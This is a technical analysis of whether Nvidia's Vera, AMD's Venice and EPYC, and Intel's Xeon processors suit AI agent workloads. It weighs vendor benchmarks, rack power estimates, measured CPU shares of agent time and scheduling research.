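AMD estimated each server's power use by adding the power ratings of its processors and an allowance for other components. It had no published measurements of Vera's efficiency to use because Phoronix was not allowed to release any, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC*.

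AMD's figures for Venice have varied. In July it described a rack of 49,152 Venice cores that draws 269 kilowatts and compared it with Nvidia's rack of 22,528 Vera cores, which it estimated would draw 185 kilowatts. The Venice rack would contain 96 two-socket servers at 2.8 kilowatts each, and the Vera rack 128 servers at about 1.45 kilowatts each. By these figures, a Venice server would draw 1.94 times as much power as a Vera server, rather than 1.41 times.

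The processors cannot account for the difference, because 192 Venice chips at 600 watts and 256 Vera chips at 450 watts both draw about 115 kilowatts at their full ratings. The rest of the power must go to memory, networking, cooling and other equipment, and AMD may have allowed more for these in the July rack than in the June one.

With the higher power figure, Venice's overall lead per rack falls from 3.30 to about 2.4. On the 2026 SPEC test alone, the lead falls to about 15 per cent. This pessimistic case for AMD combines a measured score for Vera with two estimates of rack power. But it shows how much the advantage depends on what else is in the rack, for which neither company has published measurements.

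Tom's Hardware's *AMD fires back at Nvidia* raised another objection, that performance does not grow in proportion to the number of servers because network links and heat limit the gains. This matters more for a large database spread across a rack than for thousands of sandboxes that run mostly independently. The objection applies to all four processors.

### Services around agents, and agents themselves

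None of the six workloads includes an agent. HotHardware's *AMD Claims 256-Core Zen 6 EPYC CPU Smokes NVIDIA Vera* described most of them as standard data center benchmarks, and AMD acknowledged that the set does not model a whole agent task. The shop's agent might use a database like the one in the model, but it spends much of its CPU time building a program and running tests, which have no direct equivalent in the model. Web serving and caching also favor dense chips because they divide easily among many cores.

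AMD filled part of this gap in July. In tests described in *Agentic AI* (2026), AMD recorded the commands that a leading AI model issued while completing tasks such as searching code, compressing files and preparing documents for search. It then replayed the commands on each processor, adding sessions until total throughput stopped rising. Other tests covered databases, similarity search, small language models and web serving.

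Across all these stages, the EPYC 9965 did 82 per cent more work than the Xeon 6980P, and Venice did 174 per cent more. These results are for single processors. Combined with the June power estimates, they imply that a rack of EPYC 9965s would do 1.8 times as much work as a rack of Xeons, and a rack of Venice chips 2.3 times as much. The June model implied 1.6 and 2.3 times, so it predicted AMD's later measurements of x86 chips fairly well, including those of recorded agent work. AMD did not test Vera in July, so these results do not check the weakest part of the model.

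### The claim of faster cores

AMD also claims to beat Vera on speed per core, though with different chips. In June it estimated that a 64-core Venice would be 27 per cent faster per core than Vera, and a 96-core version 11 per cent faster.

AMD's arithmetic is correct. It estimated that a server with two 64-core chips would do 0.92 times as much total work as a Vera server. The AMD server has 64/88, or 0.73, times as many cores, so it would do about 1.27 times as much work per core. For the 96-core chip, AMD divided 1.21 by 96/88 to get 1.11. But the scores for Vera and Venice were both estimates, so the 27 per cent per-core advantage is no more certain than the rack results.

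AMD did not adjust this comparison for power either. Itdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* lists the EPYC 9586F, a 64-core Venice chip designed for high clock speeds, at 500 watts. If AMD meant that chip, each core uses 7.8 watts, compared with 5.1 for Vera at its highest power setting. AMD's chip would then use about 50 per cent more power per core for 27 per cent more speed.

In July, AMD replaced its estimate for Vera with Nvidia's score of 925. AMD reported 1,210 for a server with two 96-core Venice chips. That is 6.30 per core across 192 cores, compared with 5.26 per core across Vera's 176. Tom's Hardware's *AMD exec was ‘very happy’ to see Nvidia‘s Vera performance results* put AMD's per-core lead at 18.8 per cent, but that figure comes from rounding the per-core scores first. The unrounded lead is 19.9 per cent, so AMD's claim of 20 per cent is accurate.

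Tom's Hardware had a stronger case when it questioned the chip. AMD listed it at 600 watts, but the 96-core model it has announced, the EPYC 9686F, is rated at 500. At 600 watts, each AMD core would get 22 per cent more power than a Vera core, which is about the same as the AMD core's speed advantage.

The 256-core Venice, the chip behind AMD's biggest rack claims, has slower cores than Vera. Its score of 2,070 works out at 4.04 per core, 23 per cent below Vera's. AMD can offer either more total work than Vera or faster cores, depending on the chip.

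### Intel's dense racks

For its model, AMD chose a convenient Intel chip, the Xeon 6980P, which has large, fast cores. Intel also makes a denser processor for racks full of small jobs, the Xeon 6+, which has up to 288 smaller "efficiency" cores. Futurum's *Can AMD EPYC Extend Its Lead Over Vera and Xeon* criticized AMD for omitting the Xeon 6+, which Intel designed for the kind of workloads AMD chose.

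Intel proposed a liquid-cooled rack with 36,864 cores, built with the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, at the Computex trade show days before AMD's post. The rack holds 128 of the 288-core chips and has about 64 per cent more cores than Nvidia's Vera rack. By October, according to Futurum, Intel was describing racks of 46,000 cores. Like AMD, Intel can promise that existing x86 software will run on its chips.

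Intel claims that a Xeon 6+ rack can run up to 150,000 agents. The rack has 36,864 cores, so that would be about four agents per core, which is plausible only if most of them are waiting for the model or something else at any given moment. AMD counts one agent per thread. Nvidia counts one sandbox per core, which would give Intel's rack about 37,000 agents. The companies' agent totals per rack are therefore not comparable, and none of them measures how long an agent waits for its results.

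Itdaily noted that the Xeon 6+ competes with only part of the Venice range because it lacks fast cores, though it considered the chip suitable for running sandboxes. Intel's next processor with fast cores, Diamond Rapids, is due in 2027 with up to 192 of them. Until then, Intel's case against Vera rests mainly on density. There seem to be no independent tests of a full Xeon 6+ rack on agent work.

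### Venice since the June model

Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said on 3 November that the company had begun shipping Venice for revenue in the third quarter (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). She expected the first systems from server makers before the end of the year and said cloud companies were installing the chips for services to launch in early 2027.

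AMD also has a rack design for it, called Helion, which holds up to 144 processors. With the 256-core chip, a full rack has 36,864 cores, the same number as Intel's Foxconn rack and a quarter fewer than the rack AMD described in July.

On 10 November Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 EPYC ‘Venice’ deep dive and benchmarking* reported tests of the 256-core and 96-core chips on Python, databases, compilation and other work. Two 256-core chips were up to 93 per cent faster than the previous generation. The June model was based on a gain of roughly 70 per cent per server, which is compatible with a best case of 93 per cent. The outlet also concluded that the 96-core chip "outclasses" Vera, which supports AMD's later claim about speed per core. These tests were of servers, and no measured comparison of full Venice and Vera racks has been published yet.

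Buyers may have trouble getting the chips. AMD stressed in a June post that customers could build dense racks immediately, but StorageReview reported in July that demand for AMD's top processors exceeded supply and that delivery times had lengthened.

AMD does not think dense chips suit every job. In the second half of 2027, it plans to release Verano, a processor with up to 72 fast cores and the same type of low-power memory as Vera. Verano is mainly a host for GPUs, but AMD expects some customers to use it for general work where performance per watt matters most.

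### What moving from x86 to Arm requires

HotHardware considered software compatibility perhaps the most convincing part of AMD's case. A program compiled for x86 will not run directly on Vera, so its developer has to recompile it for Arm.

Agents' programs often come as source code, which makes the switch to Arm easier. The shop's Python files can stay as they are if the sandbox has Arm versions of the interpreter and any compiled packages the shop uses. Common tools already have Arm versions. In its July tests, AMD ran the recorded agent sessions on Graviton5, an Arm processor from Amazon's cloud business, using tools such as git, grep and Python libraries.

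A program that runs on Arm may still need tuning. Graviton5 has 192 cores, the same number as the EPYC 9965. AMD's chip was 1.3 times as fast as Graviton5 on a mix of databases but four times as fast on a similarity search. The processors differ, so the gap cannot all be due to software, but x86 programs often contain hand-written instructions for processing rows of numbers, and the programs need Arm equivalents of these to run fast on Arm.

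Moving multithreaded programs to Arm can expose subtler bugs, because x86 processors are stricter than Arm ones about the order in which one thread sees another's writes to memory. A program with a mistake in how its threads coordinate may work for years on x86 and then fail occasionally on Arm.

In a white paper on Venice, AMD (2026) argued that much of the work of switching to Arm lies outside the program, in build files, test systems, drivers and monitoring tools. A company may also have to run old and new servers side by side while it checks the results. AMD has an interest in making the switch sound expensive, and a company that writes its own software can spread the cost over thousands of servers. SpaceXAI would have to do some of this work anyway, because every Vera Rubin rack it buys for Grok contains Arm CPUs.

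Customers' programs are harder to move than the operator's own. Suppose the shop gives the agent a container (a package with a program and everything it needs to run) that includes a payment program its supplier provides only for x86. SpaceXAI cannot recompile that program without the source code. It could run the program through an emulator, which translates x86 instructions into Arm ones, but the translation would slow the program down. Halving the program's speed would more than cancel the speed advantage of up to 1.8-fold that Nvidia claims for Vera.

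Even when an Arm version exists, the shop may want to run its tests on x86 because its website runs on x86. Code that passes on Arm could still fail on the live x86 servers.

The simplest solution is to keep some x86 servers for jobs that require them. Nothing in the August announcement rules this out, but SpaceXAI would have to maintain two versions of its sandbox software and predict how many of each kind of server it needs. The cost depends on how many of its agents' jobs require x86, which SpaceXAI has not published.

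## How much of an agent's time is spent on the CPU

How much the CPU holds an agent back depends on the agent's task. An agent that reads one file and then writes a long answer hardly uses the CPU, while the online shop's agent has to build a program and run its tests, sometimes more than once. Nvidia wants to sell faster cores, and AMD and Intel want to sell more cores, but all three assume that CPUs hold agents back.

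*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of time that five kinds of agent spend on the CPU. The researchers work at the Georgia Institute of Technology and at Intel, which has an interest in showing that CPUs matter. One of their two machines combined a 64-core Intel Xeon with an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU. The other was Nvidia's GH200, which joins a 72-core Grace CPU to a faster GPU, the H200. The models had at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than today's leading models have.

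| Agent | Work outside the model | Share of time, Xeon and RTX Pro 6000 | Share of time, Grace and H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval (Haystack) | searching 115 GB of text | 81–83% | up to 89% |
| Chemistry, heavy molecules (ChemCrow) | calculating a molecule's 3D shape | 85% | 88% |
| Chemistry, medium molecules (ChemCrow) | the same | about 42% | about 47% |
| Web research (LangChain) | summarizing web pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
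| Coding (SWE-Agent) | running shell commands and Python | 25–38% | up to 65% |
| Mathematics (Toolformer) | querying an online calculator | about 12% | about 23% |

The two chemistry rows use the same tool, but the CPU's share roughly doubles with heavier molecules. An average for agents therefore means little without a description of their tasks.

Some of this time doesn't depend on the operator's CPUs. Toolformer's calculator is WolframAlpha, an online service, so the agent spends most of its tool time waiting for another company's server. The web research agent also has to download pages, and download times varied so much with the network that the researchers left them out of their later tests.

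Document retrieval is also a special case, because the agent used exact search, which compares a question with every entry in the collection. Many search systems use approximate methods that check only a small part of it, and an operator could switch to one without buying a new chip. When the researchers ran more than 16 or 32 retrieval requests together, the shared cache and the disk limited performance, and faster cores would do little to change that.

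Chip companies tend to quote the top of the range. Arm's *The agentic inflection point*, which promotes Arm's own server CPU, cites Georgia Tech for the claim that CPU operations cause 90.6 per cent of agentic latency. The number appears to come from an earlier version of the same study. The highest figure in the current version is 89 per cent, which applies only to document retrieval.

### Why a faster GPU raises the CPU's share

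Suppose a coding task takes 100 seconds, of which the tools take 38 and the model 62. If the operator installs a GPU that runs the model three times as fast, the model takes about 21 seconds and the whole task about 59. The tools still take 38 seconds, which is now 65 per cent of the total.

The CPU's workload has not grown, but it now accounts for the larger part of the wait because GPUs have become faster. Each new generation of GPUs increases the CPU's share again, so Nvidia creates some of the demand for faster CPUs by selling faster GPUs.

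The example uses the highest coding shares that Raj and colleagues found on their two machines, and they explain the difference in the same way. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the GPU, because the second machine also had a different CPU. The web research agent's summarizing took a slightly *smaller* share of the time on the machine with the faster GPU.

Heavy use of a GPU reduces the share of an agent's time spent on the CPU. GPUs process several requests together in a batch, which increases total output but slows each request. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, tested this with an agent that operates a desktop computer. When the model handled one request at a time, it took 7 milliseconds per token (a word or fragment of a word), and the desktop was the slower part. With batches of four, each token took 30 milliseconds, and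 the model became the slower part. Tests on a laboratory machine with a single user can therefore overstate the CPU's importance in a busy data center.

### What a faster CPU would save

Amdahl's law uses these shares to calculate how much a faster CPU speeds up a whole task. If CPU work takes up a fraction *p* of the task's time and runs *s* times as fast, the whole task runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. The table applies this to a 100-second task, with *s* set to 1.8, the highest speed-up Nvidia claims for Vera.

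| CPU share at the start | New duration | Speed-up of the whole task | Limit with an infinitely fast CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 94.7 s | 1.06× | 1.14× |
| 38% | 83.1 s | 1.20× | 1.61× |
| 65% | 71.1 s | 1.41× | 2.86× |
| 89% | 60.4 s | 1.65× | 9.09× |

Vera could save the coding agent on the first machine at most 17 seconds in every 100. That is useful, but the programmer would probably notice it less than the figure of 1.8 suggests. Where the CPU takes up 12 per cent of the agent's time, eliminating that time entirely would save less than making the GPU a fifth faster.

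These results are upper limits because they assume that the new chip speeds up everything counted as tool time. It would not speed up downloads or disk reads. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also found that more than doubling a processor's clock speed made one agent's CPU-side work only 1.15 times as fast.

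A CPU's share of the time also differs from its share of the electricity, which matters because Nicolls hopes for more useful work per watt. When Raj and colleagues ran up to eight requests at once on the Grace machine, the CPU used only 10 to 16 per cent of the coding agent's dynamic energy (the energy used above the idle level). It used 33 per cent with 128 requests, and 61 per cent for document retrieval. A more efficient CPU would save a modest part of the energy used by a coding agent and a much larger part of that used by document retrieval. The CPU and the GPU each drew about 140 watts even when idle, so an operator pays for electricity while either one waits.

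### Whether slow CPUs leave GPUs idle

Nvidia talks about "keeping GPUs fed," which could be a larger benefit than shorter waits. If slow tool calls leave expensive GPUs idle, a better CPU could pay for itself by reducing that idle time.

An operator running thousands of agents can have the GPU process other requests while one agent's tests run on the CPU. A slow CPU then leaves the GPU idle only if it delays so many agents that too few requests reach the model, or if the waiting agents take up memory that other requests need.

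Raj and colleagues overloaded the CPU by doubling a batch of web research requests from 64 to 128. With more processes than cores, the average time for summarizing roughly doubled, while the time for the model's step hardly changed. The GPU sat idle during the CPU stage, and the CPU had little to do afterwards.

All 128 requests had started together, which exaggerates the effect. But the researchers also tested requests that arrived at random. With up to 256 admitted at once to the 72-core machine, they calculated that the CPU's load was 1.5 times its capacity at 11 requests a second and 3.2 times at 14. At those loads the CPU falls behind and the GPU runs short of work. The operator then needs more total CPU capacity, from either faster cores or more of them.

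The second problem is memory. As a model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text again at every step. The cache usually stays in the GPU's memory while the agent waits for a tool. Chang and colleagues measured up to 11 GB for one coding session with a large model. Eight sessions of that size would fill 88 GB, not counting the model itself. Once the memory is full, the GPU can't take on another request, even if its arithmetic units have spare capacity.

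Faster tools help here because each cache waits for less time. If agents start 1,000 tool calls a second and each takes two seconds, 2,000 caches are waiting at any moment. With tools 1.8 times as fast, the number falls to about 1,100.

People cause much longer waits than tools do, however, and a faster CPU would not shorten them. Chang and colleagues, who include engineers at Alibaba and ByteDance, examined one day of records from a public coding agent, covering 35,037 sessions. The median session spent 20 per cent of its lifetime running the model or its tools. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, often while the agent waited for a person's approval or a new instruction. The service deleted caches after five minutes, and 59 per cent of sessions lost theirs at least once. Rebuilding the caches accounted for 31.5 per cent of the estimated cost.

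Operators can also move a waiting cache to cheaper memory and bring it back when the tool finishes. This works best if they know how long the tool will take. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) proposes software that estimates the time left from a running tool's own progress messages, such as how many tests are complete. The operator can then leave the cache where it is if the shop's tests will finish in a second, or move it and free the memory for someone else if they need another five minutes.

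### Why training is different

An operator cannot fill idle GPU time as easily in reinforcement learning, because a training step needs the scores from its own batch of attempts. Serving other users' requests might keep the GPUs busy, but it would not advance the training.

A few slow sandboxes can hold up the whole step if the laboratory waits for every result. If a batch uses 1,000 sandboxes and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being slow, the chance that none of them is slow is about 1 in 23,000.

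It could instead set a deadline and discard late results, but that wastes the GPU time spent on those attempts. Or it could use them in a later step, but by then the model has changed and the scores reflect its current behavior less accurately.

Nvidia adds that time limits affect what a model can learn. A correct program may earn no credit because its tests took too long, which is most likely with hard problems that need many tests in sequence. Cores that are 50 per cent faster would let more of those tests finish in time. A longer time limit would also do this, but it would slow training.

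The gain still depends on the CPU's share of each step. Suppose the model takes 60 seconds to write its attempts, the slowest sandbox then takes 30 seconds, and updating the model takes another 30. The GPUs are idle for a quarter of the step. Sandboxes 1.8 times as fast would shorten the step from 120 seconds to about 107, so the laboratory could complete 12.5 per cent more steps in a day. It would gain less if it already ran one batch's tests while the model wrote the next batch.

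Reinforcement learning may also explain why AI companies want so many CPUs. Nvidia says every AI factory, its term for a large AI data center, needs "millions of CPU cores". One million cores would fill about 44 of its Vera racks. Nvidia sells the CPUs, and its post has no figures for how often late sandboxes make a laboratory lose a training step. Independent measurements from the leading laboratories don't seem to exist either.

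### What better scheduling achieved on the same hardware

If CPUs and GPUs sit idle because work reaches them at the wrong time, an operator can try to fix the timing before buying new processors. Raj and colleagues tested two ways to fix the timing.

The first method, COMB (CPU-Aware Overlapped Micro-Batching), limits CPU use to roughly one or two requests per core at once. In a large batch, it also starts one group's tool work while the GPU is still processing the previous group. When requests arrive at random times, the limit alone spreads out the work.

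On the Grace machine, the researchers lowered the limit for web research from 256 requests to 64. At 13 requests a second, this raised throughput 1.7-fold. It also cut the median time per request, including time in the queue, by a factor of 1.6 and the 90th-percentile time by a factor of 1.8. These gains required no new hardware and are close to the best speed-up that Nvidia claims for Vera.

The comparison favours COMB, because the original limit of 256 was set for the GPU without regard to the CPU. An operator who already keeps the number of running sandboxes close to the number of cores would see much less improvement. COMB can also help some users at the expense of others. In a test with a single batch of 128, running smaller groups without overlapping them made the median web research request 1.65 times as fast but slowed later requests by about 16 per cent. For the coding agent, later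 requests ran at about 70 per cent of their former speed, and overlapping the groups recovered part of the loss.

The second method, Mixed Agentic Scheduling (MAS), deals with requests that need different hardware. A simple question needs only the GPU but may be stuck in a queue behind hundreds of agents waiting to run code. MAS reserved 64 of 224 places for requests that mostly use the CPU and 128 for those that mostly use the GPU, and left 32 open to both. When only a quarter of requests mostly used the GPU, MAS cut the median time for those requests on the Xeon machine by a factor of up to 2.4.

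On a third machine with only 16 CPU cores, the same kind of request ran up to ten times as fast. But the average speedup across all requests was about 1.2-fold, and throughput rose by 6 per cent at most. MAS therefore mainly shares a machine more fairly, and it would not resolve an operator's shortage of CPU capacity.

Jirong Yang and colleagues at Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin developed a larger system called Agora, which lets other jobs use idle CPU cores until agents need them. It also places more agents on each GPU and loads the next agent's data in advance. According to Network World's *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* (2026), Agora freed about a third of the GPUs, raised the models' output by 82 per cent and cut tail latency by a factor of 2.5.

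*SwarmX* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler that uses a small neural network to predict from each prompt how long the request will take, so that short requests don't get stuck behind long ones. On a test system with 128 GPUs, the scheduler cut a coding agent's median time by 41 per cent compared with Ray, a widely used scheduler, and by 26 per cent compared with Murakkab, a newer rival. The reductions for the slowest 5 per cent were smaller, at 15 and 11 per cent. These gains came from sending model calls to better queues, so they provide little evidence about tool work.

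SwarmX has also run at the Chinese technology company Tencent, on clusters with more than a million CPU cores and nearly 1,000 GPUs. On a video conversion service that uses only CPUs, it cut the delay of the slowest 1 per cent of requests by 44 to 52 per cent. The other two production services read text in videos and identify things the videos mention or show. None of the three resembles the shop's coding agent. The researchers mention consistent gains on agents' CPU-heavy tool calls but omit the figures for lack of space.

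An agent can skip some tool calls by reusing earlier results. Chang and colleagues examined a day of searches by a question-answering agent and found that 27 per cent of distinct queries occurred more than once, accounting for about two thirds of all searches. Keeping each result for ten minutes would have saved 27 hours of searching, or 19 per cent of the total.

SpaceXAI could use better scheduling and Vera together, but it cannot multiply the two gains because both would shorten some of the same queues. A fair trial would compare Vera with SpaceXAI's current servers, with scheduling tuned on both.

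### Larger models and production fleets

The main weakness of the Georgia Tech and Intel study as a guide to Grok is that it used small models. Chang and colleagues tested ten applications, most of them with large models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. In five of the ten, work outside the main model took the largest share of the time or close to it, so the effect is not limited to small models.

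But time spent outside the main model includes more than CPU work. The desktop agent spent over 70 per cent of its time on a simulated desktop, which runs mainly on CPUs. An agent that does machine learning research spent 90 per cent of its time on experiments, which used GPUs. In a general assistant, the model took up to 90 per cent of the time for questions about films and databases, while tools took up to 84 per cent for some other tasks, including ones that involved maps.

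The time can vary just as much within one coding task. In one session, the slowest command took 171 times as long as the quickest. The slowest installed a software package, which usually involves a download, and the quickest made a small text edit.

In production data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, Yang and colleagues found that CPU use stayed low for long periods and then rose sharply when agents ran their tools. Average CPU use can therefore be low even when agents have to wait during the bursts. In a separate controlled test, one job led to 580 model calls and 552 tool calls.

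Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told Network World that tool time matched or exceeded the model's time in "more than 27 per cent of requests". If that figure is representative, the model took longer than the tools in nearly three quarters of requests. By Amdahl's law, a CPU 1.8 times as fast would speed up those requests by less than 29 per cent, even if every tool ran entirely on the CPU.

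The largest set of records comes from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analyzed a June 2026 sample of 13 million sessions and 761 million model calls. It found almost one tool call for every model call. That is about 59 of each per session, well below the hundreds of trips that Nvidia described as possible. If each tool call took two seconds, like the shop's tests, the average session would spend about two minutes on tool calls, and Vera could save at most 52 seconds of that. The model processed an average of about 125,000 tokens per call, which helps explain why caches take up so much memory.

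### How far this carries over to Grok

A larger model usually takes longer to produce each token, which lowers the CPU's share of the time. Chang and colleagues saw this when they varied the model in two roles of a research agent. The smaller model produced 51 tokens a second and the larger one 21. Using the larger model in both roles raised the models' share of the time from 38 to 49 per cent and the total running time from 10 hours to 14.

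The same change would matter a good deal for coding. If the tools take 38 seconds of a 100-second task and a larger model triples the other 62 seconds, the tools' share falls to 17 per cent. A CPU 1.8 times as fast would then speed up the task by only 8 per cent.

SpaceXAI's new GPUs should push the CPU's share of an agent's time back up, since the Vera Rubin systems it plans to buy will run Grok faster than its older hardware. More capable models may also build and test whole programs where smaller models would edit one file, and such work already needs far more sandbox resources. Chang and colleagues measured a median peak of about 0.8 GB of memory per sandbox, but up to 28 GB during compilation and testing.

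The 25 to 65 per cent that Raj and colleagues found for coding is therefore a reasonable starting point for Grok's coding agents, although the true figure could be lower. At those shares, Vera would make a task 1.13 to 1.41 times as fast if it matched Nvidia's best result on every tool call. Agents that mostly search the web or call other companies' services would probably gain almost nothing. SpaceXAI has not published how much time its agents spend on each kind of work.

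## Whether agents gain more from faster cores or from more cores

Every saving calculated so far assumes that Vera runs tools 1.8 times as fast as an x86 processor. Nvidia has promoted that figure since May but has used it to describe different things. Nvidia applied it to "task completion" in the SpaceXAI release, to sandboxes on a fully loaded chip in a technical post, and to "per-core performance" in its post about the hand-delivered servers.

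The company's published data best fit a per-core reading of the 1.8-times figure. If each of Vera's 88 cores is 1.8 times as fast as each core of a 128-core rival, Vera does only about 1.24 times as much work in total.

### Which chips and programs Nvidia compared

A footnote to the technical post identifies the rival only as "the latest x86 CPU". Nvidia's July white paper compares Vera with the EPYC 9755, a 128-core chip from AMD's Turin generation, on the 2026 SPEC integer tests. Vera scored 925, only 3 per cent above the 898 that Nvidia measured for a two-socket AMD server.

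Vera achieved its result with 176 cores, against 256 for the AMD server, so its lead per core is 50 per cent. Nvidia's chart shows leads of 70 or 80 per cent only for some programs. Nvidia published Vera's time on each of the 14 programs but only the overall score for the AMD server, and Tom's Hardware could not reconstruct the AMD server's individual times.

Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera CPU Targets Agentic AI With Lower Latency* lists Nvidia's results by type of work. Vera was up to 1.8 times as fast on Python, 1.2 times on the ClickHouse database and 2.6 times on PageRank. The 1.8 figure may therefore suit the online shop's tests, which are in Python, but 1.5 is a safer guess for an agent that uses many different programs. If a coding task takes 100 seconds on x86, including 38 seconds running tools, it would take 87 seconds on Vera with a speedup of 1.5, compared with 83 seconds at 1.8.

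The choice of the EPYC 9755 as the rival chip also helped Nvidia. ServeTheHome pointed out that it has neither AMD's fastest cores nor its highest total output. Its clock reaches 4.1 GHz, while AMD's high-frequency chips reach 5.0 GHz. ServeTheHome still expected Vera to stay ahead per core after adjusting for clock speed. It found published total-output scores above 1,000 for EPYC 9755 servers and above 1,200 for AMD's denser Turin chips, though with AMD's own compiler.

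A buyer could cite results from the same program in favour of either chip. Vera's server ran 352 copies of the SQLite database in 250 seconds, while the 192-core EPYC server whose SPEC result came up earlier ran 768 copies in 427 seconds. The AMD server completed 28 per cent more copies per second, but each copy took 71 per cent longer. AMD estimates that its server draws 1.18 times as much power, which would reduce its lead to about 8 per cent when measured by work done per watt. This is only one program out of 14, and the two servers may have used different compilers.

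Extra cores also don't help a program that is short of memory bandwidth or slowed by traffic between dies. In Nvidia's PageRank test, 32 Vera cores did 29.3 times the work of one, while 32 cores of the AMD chip did a little over 10 times the work of one. However, few agents spend much time ranking graphs as this test does. Ian Buck of Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the company's design trade-off "will come at the cost of the legacy workload".

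### The Phoronix tests

Nvidia invited Michael Larabel, the founder of Phoronix, to its Santa Clara headquarters to run some of the first public tests of a Vera chip. He published the results on 26 May in *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks* (Larabel, 2026). The chip had a power limit of 450 watts and ran a version of Ubuntu Linux that Nvidia had configured.

The tests included code compilation, Python, Java, databases, file compression, video encoding and memory bandwidth. Nvidia restricted them to the chip's "intended markets and target use-cases", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU*, and Larabel called them a "small subset" of what he would normally run. But he already used these standard programs on other servers, so the restriction limits how far the averages generalize more than it casts doubt on the individual results.

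AMD's model used Vera's 1.63-fold gain over Grace. Vera was also, on average, 1.10 times as fast as AMD's EPYC 9575F and 1.55 times as fast as Intel's Xeon 6980P, according to Wccftech. These averages are geometric means, and a few large wins raised them. Tom's Hardware noted that Vera was far ahead on a Lua benchmark, ClickHouse and a set of Java programs, but did not win most tests outright.

The EPYC 9575F is the most relevant comparison because it has 64 fast cores, with a top clock of 5.0 GHz. Vera has 37.5 per cent more cores but was only 10 per cent faster. If every test had kept every core busy, AMD's cores would have been about 25 per cent faster than Vera's. Many of the tests don't use every core, so the true gap is probably smaller, and which chip leads depends on the test. Vera had the best result per core when compiling the Linux kernel, while the 9575F beat it when compiling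 the gem5 hardware simulator.

Vera's advantage per core is large against x86 chips with 128 cores, but small or absent against x86 chips that AMD designed for speed. A company that wanted fast cores for its agents could buy them from AMD before Vera came out.

Phoronix could not test power efficiency, and there still seem to be no independent figures for the power Vera draws while running agents. Without such figures, nobody outside the two companies can check Nicolls's expectation of more useful work per watt.

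### A test with a real agent

DeepInfra, a cloud company that runs AI models and agents, designed its own test and published it in July as *We Benchmarked NVIDIA Vera, the CPU for Agents. Here's What We Measured* (2026). The company replayed recorded traffic from one of its production agents so that differences between runs came from the CPU, not the model. The work consisted of orchestration, starting sandboxes and moving data through memory. The test used 20 cores on each chip, with one thread per core.

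DeepInfra timed one orchestration step with little isolation, which comes close to the chip's bare speed, and again inside a microVM, a small virtual machine that keeps each customer's code separate. DeepInfra uses microVMs in production.

| Processor | Little isolation | In a microVM | Vera's speed-up, little isolation | Vera's speed-up, microVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 29 ms | 58 ms | – | – |
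| AMD Turin | 35 ms | 87 ms | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| Intel Granite Rapids | 51 ms | 103 ms | 1.8× | 1.8× |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids | 64 ms | 122 ms | 2.2× | 2.1× |

DeepInfra's conclusion that Vera beat Nvidia's claim of 1.8 "by a wide margin" holds only against Sapphire Rapids, the slowest chip in the test. Vera roughly matched the claim against Granite Rapids (the unrounded figures are 1.76 and 1.78) and fell short of it against AMD. DeepInfra had settled on the measurement before it received Vera, which is good practice.

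The company then added agents until the slowest 1 per cent of responses took more than six seconds. Vera's 20 cores handled 256 agents, compared with 160 for the others and, at best, 192 for Granite Rapids. This is probably the best public evidence for Vera, because it counts agents at a fixed limit on delay. But giving every chip 20 cores removes AMD and Intel's claimed advantage of having more cores.

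At 12.8 agents per core, a full Vera chip would handle about 1,130 agents, while a 192-core AMD chip at eight per core would handle about 1,540. Neither number is realistic, because AMD's dense chips have slower cores and agents on a full chip compete for cache and memory. When DeepInfra ran a whole Vera chip, it reached 574 agents within the limit before the software that starts microVMs became the bottleneck, so factors other than core speed and core count can limit a server first.

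In many cases, isolation slowed work more than a poor choice of CPU did. Typical work took 1.5 to 2 times as long in microVMs, and starting a process took roughly 5 to 13.5 times as long. An operator might gain as much from better sandbox software as from a new processor.

DeepInfra had early access to Vera and says it is planning around the Vera Rubin platform, so it has a stake in Vera's success. Its results are still more useful than the customer tests in Nvidia's slides, whose baselines HotHardware found vague. In one of those tests, jobs at the AI search company Perplexity finished about 1.5 times as fast. There seems to be no later test of agents on Vera with both a published method and full results.

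### One chip at different speeds

Adiletta and colleagues at Brown University isolated the effect of core speed by changing one setting at a time on a single desktop processor, Intel's Core i9-14900KS, using only its eight fast cores. Comparing two chips can't isolate that effect because the cores, memory, cache and compiler all change together.

The researchers recorded a 30-billion-parameter model working on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. They kept the 39 of 47 tasks that ran without an error caused by the model. They then replayed the same model responses on every setting, simulated the GPU's delay and subtracted it from the results. The table gives the speed-up in the median time for the CPU's part of a task.

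| Change | One agent | Eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| Core clock from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz | 1.15× | 1.34× |
| One core to four | 1.03–1.05× | – |
| Clock of the shared cache and interconnect from 1 GHz to 3 or 4 GHz | up to 1.05× | up to 1.15× |
| Memory data rate doubled | no clear gain | – |

For a single agent, the evidence supports Nvidia's case for faster cores. Three extra cores saved at most half a second on a median task of 11 seconds, and going from four cores to eight added almost nothing. The agent typically runs one command at a time, so most of the extra cores are idle.

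The faster clock helped more than extra cores did. By Amdahl's law, its speed-up of 1.15 means that only about a quarter of the median task's CPU-side time depended on the clock. The speed-up with eight agents implies a share of a little under half. The study doesn't establish what took up the rest of the time, but downloads, disk access and commands that wait are likely candidates.

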